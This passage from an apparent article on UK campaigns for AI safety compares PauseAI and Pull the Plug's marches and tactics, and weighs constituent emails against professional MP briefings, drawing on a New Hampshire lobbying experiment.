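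A full-time PauseAI volunteer answered that the march was for the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them, and that diluting the message had done little harm. Supporters also argued at length in PauseAI UK's group chat about whether to say "techbro", and one thought those who wanted to drop the word had won.

The organisers' accounts don't settle which group brought more people. Miller wrote in his review that the two were equally represented, and later added that PauseAI had more sign-ups. Another marcher, also going by sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. Even if only half the 300 came for PauseAI, that was several times its turnout the previous summer. In November PauseAI UK attracted hundreds under its own name, with placards such as "AI is an extinction threat", so it may have needed partners less by then.

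The groups also differ over tactics. In the autumn Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, sent activists into a London hotel to disrupt a technology industry dinner. At another event, a member climbed on a chair and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Other AI campaigns have rejected such methods. PauseAI's leaders said in 2024 that they weren't considering sit-ins and wanted to be the movement's moderate base. But MPs who have read about the disrupted dinner may confuse PauseAI with Pull the Plug.

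Pull the Plug's funding also complicates the alliance. Its organisers say an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group. Some people worried about extinction had already complained that the group's website named none of its leaders.

### Emails, meetings or professional briefings?

Campaigners disagree about which method to spend their time on. One volunteer, who had just met a shadow cabinet minister to discuss superintelligence, argued that emails aren't enough because MPs get so many and spend only seconds on each. A surgery, the volunteer said, guarantees at least ten minutes of an MP's attention. Another campaigner agreed but doubted that everyone should attend one, because people drawn to AI safety often dislike awkward conversations with strangers who think differently.

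lgonza prefers professional briefings to mass campaigning, because public support is hard to turn into commitments from MPs. The post's example is Greenpeace's Climate Vote, which collected 223,737 pledges from voters but only 10,315 emails to election candidates. The Big Ask, with its 200,000 letter-writers, is a strong counterexample from the same post. Miller thinks campaigners will need that kind of pressure to overcome industry lobbying.

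By a rough calculation, meetings take less time per signature than emails. If an email takes a minute, the 1,000 to 2,000 needed for one signature take 17 to 33 hours. Two advisers attend each 45-minute briefing and about half the uncommitted politicians sign, so ControlAI's staff spend around three hours in briefings per signature. Preparing and finding people to brief adds a lot to that, and ControlAI has to pay its advisers but not its subscribers. The three volunteers from Oxford spent just over two hours between them in their successful meeting, plus travel time.

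The methods can also reinforce each other. An MP who has had a few emails from constituents may be more willing to accept a briefing, and after a briefing may be less inclined to send the next constituent a standard reply. Very few campaigns seem to record enough to show whether this happens.

Independent research doesn't settle whether writing to British MPs changes their positions. Experiments in which researchers write to British politicians have mostly measured who gets an answer, to test whether the politicians treat people of different backgrounds equally. No published study appears to have tested whether emails about AI change politicians' positions.

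There is better evidence from New Hampshire, in the United States, where the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with groups campaigning for a bill to make workplaces smoke-free. Their supporters emailed a randomly chosen set of state legislators, who were substantially more likely than the others to vote for it. The effect in Britain is probably smaller. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 part-time members who each represent a few thousand people, whereas a British MP has tens of thousands of constituents, staff to answer emails, and party managers who expect loyalty.

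ControlAI could copy the experiment by asking only subscribers in a random half of constituencies to write to their MPs. But if 10,000 emails produce at most ten signatures, the difference between the two halves would be hard to tell from chance. Counting the MPs who agree to a meeting would probably work better, because more MPs are likely to agree to meet than to sign.
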